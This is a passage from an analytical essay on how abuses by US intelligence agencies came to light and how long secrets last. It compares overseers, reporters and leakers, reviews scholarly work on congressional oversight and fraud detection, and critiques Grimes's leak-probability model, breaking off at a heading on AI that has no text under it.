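The largest uncertainty is whether Justice Department lawyers count as overseers. They were the first outsiders to learn of the NSA's watch list, its breaches of the phone-record rules and the FBI's improper searches. The base count leaves them out because they also represent the agencies in court. Including them would raise the number of later abuses that overseers uncovered from two to four. The number would rise to five if the prisons case covered only interrogators exceeding their instructions, because the CIA's inspector general found much of that himself.

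Two of the early cases are also uncertain. The House members who heard about COINTELPRO were told so little that perhaps they should not count as knowing. The two chairmen who heard about the telegrams in 1948 ran the Judiciary committees, which had no particular duty to supervise intelligence. If the chairmen don't count, the Church Committee's investigators were the first outsiders to learn of the telegram program, and the early overseers made one real discovery.

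The number of times overseers told the public first changes less. It would rise if the Church Committee got credit for the leak about the telegrams, which probably came from its staff, or for revealing how far the FBI had gone against King. It would fall if the release of a court opinion counted as the government's act and not the court's. The Page case counts for the overseers even if readers dismiss the Republicans' accusation as partisan, because the next credible report came from the inspector general. Whichever combination of these choices is used, overseers told the public first in fewer than half of the sixteen cases.

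The count of who acted first is the easiest to change, because opening an inquiry is enough to count as acting. The CIA's inspector general began his interrogation review in January 2003, a month after the *Post* first described harsh methods at secret sites, so one case drops out if the disclosure is dated to that story. Another drops out if the action in the Page case is taken to be the inspector general's review, which came after the public accusation. In the one early case, the copying of telegrams, the NSA had stopped the practice before the Church Committee got an answer.

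The improvement after 1976 could be luck. If the three cases in which overseers told the public first were distributed at random among the sixteen, all three would be in the later group one time in ten. For the cases in which overseers acted, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to the later group about one time in seventeen. Both calculations overstate the strength of the evidence because they assume that the cases are independent. One newspaper story exposed both CHAOS and the mail opening, and three of the later cases grew out of the NSA's work after September 2001.

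The three abuses that overseers first made public were all among the five FBI cases in the table. Overseers were not the first to reveal any of the nine CIA and NSA cases.

The median lag was about eleven and a half years in the early group and just under four in the later one. With the table's alternative lags (except the Army's 30 years, which depends on tracing its work back to 1940), the medians are about thirteen and three and a half, so a few debatable dates do not account for the difference. But the later median is low partly because of when the counting stops. Seven of the eight later abuses began after 2000, and only the secrets from those years that came out quickly can be in the table yet. An abuse that began in 2010 will become public in 2027 if it takes as long to emerge as COINTELPRO did, and in 2040 if it takes as long as the telegrams did. Abuses may well come to light sooner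 than they used to, but these medians exaggerate the change.

### Johnson's shocks

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, argues in his "shock theory" that members of Congress give the intelligence agencies routine and mostly perfunctory attention until the public learns of a scandal or failure. They then investigate hard, pass reforms, watch closely for a while and lose interest again.

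Johnson, in *Intelligence*, counts an event as an alarm if leading newspapers cover it for several weeks running, with at least a few stories on the front page. The *New York Times* ran 200 stories on the CIA between June and December 1974, nine of them on the front page in December. As Iran-contra broke in late 1986, it ran front-page stories on possible abuses connected with Nicaragua: eleven in October, eleven in November and eighteen in December. Johnson lists twelve major steps that Congress took on intelligence between 1974 and 2006, and finds that eleven followed an alarm. The exception was a 1982 law the CIA wanted, which punishes people who reveal the names of secret officers.

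He also lists ten alarms between 1941 and 2003. They occurred about once every seven and a half years, not counting the supposed CIA role in Watergate, which came to little. Six of the ten were failures, such as Pearl Harbor and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, and four were scandals. Of the six alarms he rates as major, only domestic spying and Iran-contra concerned abuses.

Johnson later compared press coverage with oversight for the ten shocks since 1947 that he considered most important. Oversight was usually more vigorous when coverage was heavier. He left out the CIA's harsh interrogations, though he acknowledged that others might include them.

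The pattern is plausible, but Johnson's method exaggerates the evidence for it. He includes press coverage in his definition of an alarm, so he could hardly have found Congress responding to an alarm that the newspapers had ignored. Congressional investigations also generate news, so heavy coverage may partly result from vigorous oversight. He also counts the Patriot Act as a response, although it gave the agencies more power.

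The classification of years is also loose. In 2003 Johnson counted roughly three years of intense investigation since 1975 and 28 of routine supervision. The later chapter gives about six and 25, so the number of routine years fell even though more time had passed.

Press coverage alone is clearly not enough to bring about a major investigation or substantial legislation. In early 2006 the newspapers wrote a great deal about the warrantless wiretapping, but Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency and resisted a major investigation. Slick (2018) points out in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, a review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*, that the Snowden leaks produced months of front-page stories but only modest legislation, which Johnson concedes.

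In a harsher review of *Spy Watching* in the CIA's own journal, Manosevitz (2018) complains that the book's main examples are dated and that Congress and others have already dealt with them, so they show oversight working well. He also objects that Johnson mixes abuses with failures such as the September 11 attacks, which have nothing to do with whether anyone obeyed the law. He criticizes the data as well. A chart of covert action from 1947 to 2015 runs from "low" to "high" with no numbers on the axis, and it doesn't show how many operations broke the law.

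Manosevitz was a CIA analyst writing about a proposal to supervise the CIA more closely, but his last two objections are sound. Most of Johnson's alarms are failures, and a failure such as an attack is obvious when it happens, whereas somebody usually has to reveal an abuse. The complaint about dated examples is weaker, because Iran-contra and the bulk phone records led to reforms only after outsiders had exposed them, which is the pattern Johnson describes.

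Johnson's work therefore bears mainly on the claim about acting. It supports the view that Congress makes its largest efforts after the press raises an alarm. It provides little evidence about the smaller corrections that overseers make in secret, because those never reach a newspaper.

### Covert action and the risk of exposure

War on the Rocks (2019) describes a dataset by the political scientist Lindsay O'Rourke, who identified 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. More than 60 percent failed, and most did not stay covert. O'Rourke started with operations and then looked at which ones came out, which is a better way to measure exposure than starting with scandals. But she could include only operations that left some trace for a historian to find, so the true share that stayed secret is probably higher.

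Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argued that a dense communications network in the target country makes a covert mission more likely to be exposed, and that leaders who expect this will choose another method. Among declassified American military and electoral interventions against foreign governments during the Cold War, they found that leaders chose covert action less often where networks were dense. The result held for five measures of those networks and in placebo tests, which check that a method does not find an effect where there should be none.

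Joseph and Poznansky's study measures what leaders chose, not exposure itself. They infer from those choices that leaders were worried about exposure, and support this with examples from national security archives. They also suggest that covert operations of the Cold War kind may be over. That looks doubtful, since Johnson noted in 2003 that covert action had again become a major part of American policy, above all in Afghanistan. But Afghanistan had very few telephones in 2001, so the example is stronger evidence against their prediction than against their theory.

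An operation can also come to light without a leak. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study what audiences can infer from circumstantial evidence. If a hostile government falls at a convenient moment, people will suspect the country that wanted it gone. Joseph and Malis show that that country can reduce suspicion by taking some ineffective public action at the same time, to give people another explanation for the outcome. Their example is the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala.

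Outsiders rarely get that kind of clue about domestic surveillance. A coup has a visible result, but people still receive their telegrams after the NSA copies them. The high exposure rate for regime change is therefore a poor guide to how many surveillance programs have been exposed. A more useful lesson from Joseph and Poznansky is that officials may avoid secret methods when they expect exposure. If so, the programs that go ahead are disproportionately those whose managers thought they could keep them hidden.

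### Fraud, where the records are easier to reach

Corporate fraud provides many more cases for comparison. Investors lose money and can sue, companies must publish accounts, and outsiders profit from finding a fraud before others do. If official overseers are still not the first to find fraud under these conditions, secrecy cannot be the only reason that intelligence overseers are not the first to find abuses.

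Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) gives the breakdown for 216 cases. The companies' own governance brought 64 to light, and outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152. Employees account for 17 percent, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) for 15, analysts for 14, the media and industry regulators for 13 each, auditors for 11, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7. Clients, competitors, shareholders and a law firm detected the rest.

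Those percentages add up to about 100, so they must refer to the 152 cases and not to all 216. That means auditors, industry regulators and the SEC together found about 47 frauds, or 22 percent of all 216. Intelligence overseers were the first to tell the public in three of sixteen cases, or 19 percent. Three cases are too few to support a precise percentage, so the closeness of the two figures is partly luck, but it does suggest that intelligence overseers are not unusually bad at being the first to expose wrongdoing.

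The comparison also suggests that reform can help. In 2002, after several large frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors and company boards. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) report that people with an explicit mandate to look for fraud discovered 35 percent of cases before the act and slightly more than half afterwards. Intelligence overseers also did better after the reforms of the 1970s, although they had much more to improve.

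Employees who expose fraud are the closest equivalent to leakers, and they suffered similar consequences. Business Ethics reports that 82 percent of named employees who brought a fraud to light said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly changed. People who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, which helps offset these consequences. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards improved detection without increasing frivolous suits, but there is no equivalent reward for revealing an illegal wiretap.

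The 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners covers 1,921 cases worldwide of a different kind of offense, employees stealing from or cheating their own organizations. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Outside auditors found only 3 percent. The typical scheme had lasted a year when it was caught, far less time than most of the intelligence abuses took to come to light. But the examiners chose which cases to report, and they could choose only from frauds that somebody had caught.

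Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated what such studies miss. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old books closely. Reporters, investors and regulators were suspicious of those companies too. The economists compared how many existing frauds came out at Andersen's former clients with how many came out elsewhere. They concluded that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year. Some frauds must have escaped even the extra scrutiny, so the undetected share is probably above two thirds.

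### The cases nobody can count

If most fraud stays hidden in companies that publish their accounts, a good deal of abuse has probably stayed hidden in intelligence agencies, which classify their records. The tally includes only cases that became public, and this selection effect distorts it in two directions.

The counts omit abuses that no outsider ever discovered. Overseers, reporters, plaintiffs and leakers all failed to expose these, so including them would make every group's record look worse without changing who comes first.

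The count also leaves out abuses that overseers discovered and stopped in secret, and including them would change the order. Reporters normally publish the abuses they uncover, so nearly all of the press's discoveries can be counted. An inspector general who uncovers an abuse may describe it only in a classified report that the public never sees.

The counts could look very different if they included abuses that are still secret. Of the eight later cases, overseers uncovered two without the agency volunteering them, and the other six came to light in other ways. Suppose the public learns of only one in six of the abuses that overseers uncover. Overseers would then have uncovered twelve, ten of them still secret. Suppose also that another 22 abuses have gone undetected.

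| How the abuse came to light | Public | Still secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers uncovered it | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| In some other way | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| It never did | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Overseers discovered two of the eight public cases (25 percent), twelve of the eighteen abuses that anyone discovered (67 percent), and twelve of all forty abuses (30 percent). They can look negligent, impressive or mediocre depending on which total one divides by, and an outsider can see only the eight public cases.

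The result doesn't depend on the figure of one in six. If *p* is the share of overseers' discoveries that become public, two public cases imply 2/*p* discoveries in all, which is more than the other six cases whenever *p* is below one third.

*p* is plausibly below one third for small violations like those of the NSA's twelve misusers, but less plausibly for whole programs on the scale of CHAOS or the secret prisons. Stopping a program that large would involve many people, some of whom would eventually talk, and the overseers who stopped it would have good reason to want the credit. Oversight's hidden successes are therefore probably mostly cases of rules broken inside lawful programs, so weighting abuses by their seriousness would remove much of the reversal. Officials who say that oversight works well in secret may be right, but nobody can check their claim.

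Deterrence is even harder to count, because an abuse that never happened leaves no record. Only one case in the table, Iran-contra, began between 1968 and 2000. Johnson thinks the investigations of 1975 may have made intelligence officers behave better for the next decade, and fear of the new committees could explain much of the gap. The gap could also exist because nobody has looked hard enough at those years.

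The closest equivalent to the Andersen test in intelligence came in 1975, when investigators searched the files of several agencies at once. Of the eight early abuses, five were already at least partly public when that year began. The telegrams, the watch list and solid evidence of the assassination plots came out only during the search. The investigators had trouble getting documents, so they may have missed other abuses. No search as broad has covered the quarter-century that followed.

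## Why overseers tend to come second, and how long secrets last

Formal overseers can demand documents that reporters may never see. Yet in only two of the sixteen cases counted were they the first outsiders to learn of an abuse that the agency or the White House had not volunteered. Some scholars think Congress doesn't look hard enough, and others think secrecy hides too much from it. The difference matters because better incentives could make a committee work harder, but even a hardworking committee will miss a program it doesn't know exists.

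### Patrols and alarms

In the early 1980s, scholars commonly complained that Congress neglected to supervise the agencies it had created. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied that these critics had noticed only one of two kinds of oversight. In *police-patrol oversight*, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In *fire-alarm oversight*, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do.

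McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators mostly relied on alarms, with good reason. A patrol spends much of its time on offices where nothing is wrong, and it can miss violations in the offices it doesn't sample. People whom an agency has harmed already know about it, and they search for violations at their own expense. A legislator who helps them earns some gratitude. So a committee that holds few hearings may be supervising an agency quite well.

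Relying on complaints is a sensible way to supervise a factory-safety agency. If its inspectors stop visiting, injured workers and their unions will complain, and if they become too strict, the factory owners will. But when the NSA copied a telegram, nobody was in a position to complain, because the sender didn't know and the telegraph company was helping. The political scientist Amy Zegart said in an interview that think tanks and interest groups fill the gaps in what Congress knows in most fields, but in intelligence "Congress is on its own".

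Overseers can still be alerted to abuses, but that usually takes either an accident, such as the crash of a cargo plane in Nicaragua, or an insider willing to risk a career. If overseers came second only because they waited for alerts, they should have done better when they looked for abuses themselves.

Johnson found that patrolling was the normal form of intelligence oversight from 1975 to 2003 because alarms were so rare. He counts about three years of intense congressional investigations after alarms and 28 years of patrolling. Since 28 years is the whole period, he seems to count the routine work as continuing during the investigations. The committees had staff, budgets and a legal right to information over those years, but they did not uncover Iran-contra through patrolling.

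One possible reason is that routine oversight was halfhearted. Between 1975 and 1990, only about a third of members, on average, attended the intelligence committees' routine public hearings. More came to hearings about scandals, which also drew television crews. Attendance may have improved later, since a staff director on the House committee told Johnson that about 70 percent of its members had been coming in recent years. Johnson rates only nine of the committees' seventeen chairs as strong overseers.

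But a strong chair was not enough either. Iran-contra happened while Lee Hamilton and David Durenberger, both of whom Johnson counts as strong chairs, ran the House and Senate committees. Johnson finds it sobering that the affair happened under dedicated overseers, though he mistakenly names David Boren instead of Durenberger. Boren took over the Senate committee only in January 1987, after the affair had become public. Johnson concludes that overseers should put suspects under oath and check their answers even then.

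The inspector general's review of the FBI's national security letters shows what a patrol can do in better conditions. His staff read a sample of 77 case files, which is almost exactly what McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind. The staff knew the program existed, chose the files themselves, and had clear rules to compare them with. Hamilton also had a clear rule, since Congress had banned the spending in question, but he never saw Oliver North's files and had to rely on what officials told him.

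### Few votes in it

Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress has weakened its own oversight because intelligence does little to get members reelected. They can't use the intelligence committee to fund local projects such as bridges, and they can't tell voters much about their work there. Interest groups offer little help, since only 1,101 of the 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Legislators are also unlikely to lose an election for failing to find something that voters have never heard of.

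Few members of Congress know much about intelligence. In the Congress that sat in 2009 and 2010, two of the 535 members had ever worked for an intelligence agency. By comparison, typically a third or more of armed services committee members have served in the military. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics took half of the eight years a member could serve on the committee. The Senate abolished that limit in 2005, but the House still makes most members leave its intelligence committee after four two-year terms. Between 1975 and 2008, 5 percent of the House intelligence committee's members served for ten years or more, compared with 32 percent on the House Armed Services Committee.

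Congress could have made up for this with staff, but the Senate committee had 34 full-time employees in 2007, down from 40 three decades earlier. Congress's own auditors had also stayed out of the CIA for more than forty years when Zegart was writing, because the agencies and the Justice Department insisted on it.

Zegart's figures suggest that the intelligence committees are much less active than the foreign affairs committees. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including closed ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 at Foreign Relations. The figures on bills are weak evidence, because a committee with such a narrow subject will receive few bills even if it works hard. Zegart acknowledges that no data set records the phone calls through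 which staff do much of their supervising, or the plans that officials drop because they fear a hearing.

*Intelligence Oversight* (Conner, 1993) reported that senators had doubted in 1976 whether serving on the new Senate committee would do them any good, but that membership had since become coveted. Zegart's own data suggest that this was true at the time. In 1987, 73 percent of the committee's members also held top leadership posts in the Senate, compared with 33 percent in 2007. Serving on the committee won few votes in either year, so members' interest varies more than a purely electoral explanation would predict.

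Conner, a former naval intelligence officer, concluded that the system worked rather well. His main evidence was a 1991 law, passed after Iran-contra, that required presidents to approve covert actions in writing and barred retroactive approval. It passed on the second attempt, after a veto, and he saw the outcome as a practical compromise. The law is evidence that Congress and a president could agree on rules, but not that anyone in Congress would notice if a president broke them. Shortly before he stepped down as CIA director in 1993, Robert Gates said in an interview that members of Congress were still not doing enough oversight.

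The electoral explanation, which Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* develops, accounts well for Congress's thin attendance and shallow expertise. But it doesn't explain why inspectors general and surveillance court judges, who never face voters, have also learned of abuses late or only when someone told them. In the early years, some legislators also avoided learning secrets because they feared revealing them. Senator Allen Ellender, who ran a subcommittee on intelligence spending, reportedly avoided the details of the CIA's budget because he was afraid of talking in his sleep.

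### What the agency lets them see

Overseers learn most of what they know about an agency from the agency itself. By Conner's count, the CIA gave Congress more than 6,000 intelligence reports and 1,000 briefings in 1990. But the CIA chose what went into them, and most intelligence reports describe foreign countries rather than the CIA's own conduct. Johnson recalls that during the 1975 investigation, a Defense Department truck delivered enough useless paper to keep the Church Committee busy for weeks.

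Reporting rules are supposed to prevent agencies from choosing what to tell Congress, but they work only if the agencies follow them. The intelligence agencies owed the House committee 87 reports on 1 May 2002, and 92 percent were late. Officials can also cut back briefings to Congress, as the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, did on election security in 2020, according to Good Authority. Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, said that congressional oversight of intelligence faced a "historic crisis".

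Officials may withhold information from Congress because they distrust it, even when they have nothing to hide. *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2019) describes a deep distrust inside the agencies, where many people assume that members can't keep secrets and want information mainly to use against political opponents. The belief about secrets has little basis. Johnson found that nearly all leaks come from the executive branch, and he knew of only one significant breach by a member of either intelligence committee in more than 25 years. Agencies can also win overseers over with hospitality. Hamilton said they invite members to the CIA, "give them a nice dinner, court them, seduce them".

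Zegart thinks Congress makes too much of this. She doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive branch briefed Congress promptly and fully on every program, because members would not know what to ask and could not enforce their threats. In 2004, for example, Senator Jay Rockefeller revealed that the Senate intelligence committee had twice voted to cancel a costly satellite program and that the appropriations committees had overruled it. A senator complained that the appropriators usually spent about twenty minutes on the entire intelligence bill.

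The history of abuses partly supports Zegart. In seven of the sixteen cases, officials told some overseers about the program before any other outsider knew. Those overseers never shut the program down before the public found out, so informing them was clearly not enough. But most of these briefings were nothing like the ones in Zegart's thought experiment. Officials left out the dangerous techniques, or told only a handful of members and forbade them to consult anyone. Her experiment also assumes that the public does not know about the program, so it does not show what would happen if the people an agency had harmed could complain.

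Political scientists disagree about whether legislators can control officials who know more than they do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects officials to use their expertise to mislead Congress, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up, and another that expects oversight to prevent this. Some intelligence cases fit the first view and others the second, depending most often on whether the overseer had a well-informed second source. Senator Sam Ervin had one in Christopher Pyle, but Hamilton apparently did not.

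A second source also helps when officials are honest but mistaken, as some NSA officials apparently were about the phone-record rules. The surveillance court's judges needed someone who could examine the software, so better relations with the agency would not have helped.

### Secrets that nobody suspects

A right to answers is of little use to an overseer who has no reason to ask. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew for private disputes. An employee who knows that her boss held a meeting about her, but not what anyone said, faces a *shallow secret* and can ask about the meeting. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is a *deep secret*, and she won't know to ask about it.

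Pozen adapts this to governments, where some officials may know a secret that others have never heard of. He treats depth as a matter of degree and judges it by how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they learn it. A program is a very deep secret if only the unit running it knows about it. A secret is of middling depth if the executive branch has told the other branches but not the public, as was the case for years with the warrantless wiretapping and the bulk collection of phone records.

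Who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it. In Pozen's example, the CIA is planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The secret is fairly safe among intelligence officers with similar training and loyalties. But if a few Justice Department lawyers learn of the plan, they may object and take their objections to others, because their main job is to enforce the law. Something similar had already happened with the wiretapping. For the program's first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the department's legal-opinion office with clearance to assess it. Once other lawyers in the office could see his work, they concluded that part of the program had no legal basis.

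Pozen's distinction fits the record better than any explanation based on effort alone. Both abuses that overseers discovered themselves involved powers that everyone knew the FBI had, so an inspector general or a committee could ask how the FBI was using them. Two cases are not many, but the deep secrets fit the same pattern. The Senate's investigators made no progress on the NSA until two passages in a CIA file showed them what to ask about. The reporter Carl Stern likewise learned what to ask about from the word COINTELPRO on a stolen routing slip.

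The same problem limits records requests, as Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out, because nobody can request a document without suspecting that it exists. Pozen also expects illegal programs to be deeper secrets than legal ones, other things being equal, because outsiders assume that officials follow the law. If he is right, overseers will tend to know less about the illegal programs they most need to examine.

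How deep a secret seems depends on how one describes it. In 2004 informed Americans knew that the NSA intercepted communications and that the government was hunting terrorists. Described that broadly, the wiretapping was hardly a secret. But few people expected that the president had told the agency to bypass the court Congress had set up to approve such surveillance. Pozen has no general solution to this problem, but suggests asking whether the public facts gave people fair notice of what officials were doing.

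A shallow secret can be just as hard to break. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. The government's reading of the Patriot Act, for example, stayed hidden until Edward Snowden's leak, despite a lawsuit and a public warning from Senator Ron Wyden. People who suspect a secret have a reason to look for it, but they still need somebody to release the documents.

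### How many people were watching?

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, ran the Justice Department's legal-opinion office in 2003 and 2004 and was one of the lawyers who objected to the wiretapping. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that more people watched the presidency after 2001, and more effectively, than in any earlier war. He includes reporters, judges, inspectors general, agency lawyers, legislators and human rights groups, who often helped one another. A leak might prompt a lawsuit, and documents from the lawsuit might prompt another story or an official inquiry. In his view, these pressures forced President Bush to change many of his policies before leaving office, which is partly why President Obama could keep so many of the revised ones.

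Good evidence supports much of Goldsmith's argument. The lawsuit over the treatment of prisoners and the CIA inspector general's interrogation review each revealed things the other had not. But his argument is about all the watchers together, and it is compatible with formal overseers usually coming second. His book also appeared a year before the public learned for certain that the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's phone records. Many judges, lawyers and legislators were watching that program, but they had accepted it in secret, so the number of watchers was a poor guide to the amount of dissent.

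In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that judges and legislators usually know too little to tell whether a secret is justified, so they defer to the executive. If they are given more information, they work in secret too, and voters can't tell whether they are doing their job well. He concludes that unauthorized disclosures are the only credible check on the abuse of secrecy.

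Sagar does not find this reassuring, because nobody elected the leakers and most stay anonymous, so readers can't easily tell an official exposing a crime from one trying to win a policy argument. He would prefer people to reveal clear wrongdoing under their own names and disclose no more than necessary. Since fear of punishment makes that rare, he thinks the public should tolerate leaks but treat them skeptically.

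Christopher Pyle came close to Sagar's ideal when he described the Army's surveillance in a signed article after leaving the service. Snowden gave his name but took far more than he needed to expose the phone records. The officials who told the *Washington Post* about the CIA's prisons stayed anonymous, and some of them probably wanted to end a policy they had unsuccessfully argued against. Requiring sources to give their names would have protected readers from hidden motives, but it might well have kept the prisons secret for longer. Sagar goes too far in calling leaks the only credible check, because the inspector general's report on the FBI's letters was both official and believable, but his claim is more convincing for programs whose existence is secret.

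### A model of leaks

If disclosure depends so heavily on insiders, how long a secret lasts should depend on how many people know it and how likely each of them is to talk. Grimes (2016) put this into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing could not have stayed secret, but the formula can also apply to real programs.

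Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in any one year, whether on purpose or by mistake. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − *p*. If *N* people know, and they act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Over *t* years it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* × *t* times. Subtracting that from one gives the chance of at least one leak:

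probability of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

Grimes's own version treats leaks as random events that occur at a steady average rate:

L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here *L* is the chance that the secret has come out by year *t*, *e* is about 2.718, and φ is his average number of leaks per year. The two formulas give almost the same answer for small groups but differ for huge ones, because his φ can never exceed one leak a year. Even a secret that a billion people knew would take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. For the same reason, he gives a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people 3.7 years, while the simpler formula gives less than two. The simpler formula is therefore better.

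The result then depends on *p*, which Grimes estimated from three exposed secrets. The first was PRISM, the program through which the NSA obtained data from large internet companies. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis long after penicillin had become available. The third was the use of unsound methods at the FBI's forensic laboratory, which Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist there, spent years writing to his superiors about before the problems became public. For each secret, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time it came out, and solved for the lowest *p* that would make this true.

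| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | Estimated chance of exposure per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million (2.45 in 10,000) |

The highest estimate is sixty times the lowest, a difference that matters greatly for programs of a realistic size. These results come from the simpler formula.

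| People who know | Chance per person per year | Years until a leak is as likely as not | Chance of a leak within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.09 in a million | about 170 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 2.45 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 91% |
| 100 | 4.09 in a million | about 1,700 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.45 in 10,000 | 28 | 22% |

A secret shared by a thousand people might therefore come out before the next election or outlast everyone who knows it. The model is much better for comparing how long secrets are likely to last than for predicting when one will come out. Whatever *p* is, cutting the number of people from a thousand to a hundred makes the expected wait ten times longer.

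### What is wrong with the estimates

Grimes could use only secrets that had come out. If the people keeping secrets that stay hidden are more loyal or more frightened, his *p* is too high for those secrets, and they last longer than he calculates. The same selection effect distorts the counts of who came first. Grimes concedes that his *p* may be too high for this reason, but thinks his other choices more than make up for it.

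The most important of those choices is *N*. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff, though he knew that far fewer people would have been aware of the program. For Tuskegee he used the modern number of Public Health Service officers, and for the FBI laboratory a modern figure for all its forensic staff. He chose large numbers deliberately, because a larger *N* gives a lower *p*, which makes the hoaxes he wanted to refute look easier to keep secret. But it also makes the estimates a poor guide to real programs. If 300 people rather than 30,000 had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a *p* of about 4 in 10,000, higher than any figure he reports.

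The Tuskegee case has a more basic problem, because the study was not secret in the ordinary sense. Its doctors published their results in medical journals for decades. No one took the story to the press until 1972, so we can learn little from the 25 years about how well people keep secrets.

The assumption that each secret had a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out is also a guess. PRISM may have come out unusually early because one contractor happened to be willing to give up his career. If the chance of exposure by 2013 was only 5 percent, the true *p* would be about a thirteenth of his figure. Three cases are too few for good and bad luck to cancel out.

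Grimes also assumes that people decide to talk independently of one another, which they don't. An appendix to *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross 2022) gives two reasons, both of which would make secrets last longer. A person who has kept quiet for ten years is likely to keep quiet for an eleventh, and superiors can threaten several subordinates at once. But one disclosure can also set off others, so a program may go for years without a leak and then have several in a month. John O'Brien, the Army intelligence sergeant, came forward after watching a television program about Army surveillance, and officials added to Seymour Hersh's story about the CIA once he had part of it.

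Another assumption is that any leak ends a secret. Ross notes that a drunken confession to a stranger in a bar would probably convince no one. Even a newspaper report can fade from attention, as *USA Today*'s 2006 story on the phone records did, and editors can hold one back, as the *New York Times* did with the wiretapping. A model of exposure would also need the probability that people publish and believe what a source tells them. Documents raise that probability a great deal, as the court order Snowden leaked showed.

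The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, as Grimes acknowledges. Lawsuits, audits, burglaries and plane crashes all shorten the time that real programs stay secret, and the more of them there are, the less useful the formula is.

For a continuing program, Grimes keeps *N* constant, which leaves out former employees who still know the secret. Suppose a program has 100 posts, and twenty people leave and twenty join each year. After twenty years, 500 people have learned the secret. With Grimes's highest *p*, the chance of a leak over those twenty years is 39 percent if only current staff can talk, but 77 percent if former staff are just as likely to talk. Former staff may be even more likely to talk, since they have less to lose.

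For one-time secrets, such as an assassination plot, Grimes does let *N* fall as the participants die. In his example of 5,000 people, the chance that the secret has come out rises to 38 percent after 29 years and then declines. The decline can't be right, because a secret that has come out by the 29th year has also come out by the 40th. New leaks become less likely as people die, which can make the total chance level off but not fall.

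The Army's surveillance of civilians offers a rough check on the size of *p*. About 1,500 agents took part, and Pyle's article appeared roughly five years after the program began. Under Grimes's assumption of even odds, that gives a *p* of about 92 in a million, well inside his range. This is weak evidence for his estimate, because the range is so wide that a match was likely and because Pyle was not one of the 1,500 agents.

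### Small groups

Ross's main objection is that Grimes's argument does not apply to small conspiracies. With Grimes's lowest *p*, the estimate most favorable to secrecy, a secret shared by 100 people has only a 4 percent chance of leaking within a century and would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 percent chance. With his highest *p*, the chance within a century is 91 percent. But 100 people is a large number for a secret operation, and on either estimate a secret shared by ten would be expected to last ten times as long.

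The philosopher Brian Keeley suggested that small conspiracies can't stay small, because each time an investigation finds nothing, believers have to suppose that the investigators were in on it too. Ross replies that a few people can deceive the investigators. His own examples are theories about the Kennedy assassination and other famous crimes, which he doesn't claim are true, but intelligence history has better ones. The Army's staff misled its own general counsel about the computers that held its files on civilians, and Robert McFarlane only had to persuade Hamilton, not recruit him.

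Ross also doubts that anyone could measure *p* properly. Researchers would have to recruit people who are good at deceiving others, give them a major secret and threaten them with ruin if they revealed it, and no ethics board would approve this. Waiting for more secrets to come out wouldn't help either, because those would also be secrets that somebody failed to keep.

Grimes thinks that conspiracies survive mainly because few people know about them, not because those people are exceptionally discreet. Compartmentation lowers the number who know (*N*) by design. It may also lower the chance that any one of them leaks (*p*), because managers can choose colleagues who share their outlook and leave out the lawyer who might object. The NSA's copying of telegrams probably had both advantages, and as far as anyone knows, no one who worked on it in three decades went to the press.

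## Detecting misconduct in a classified AI effort

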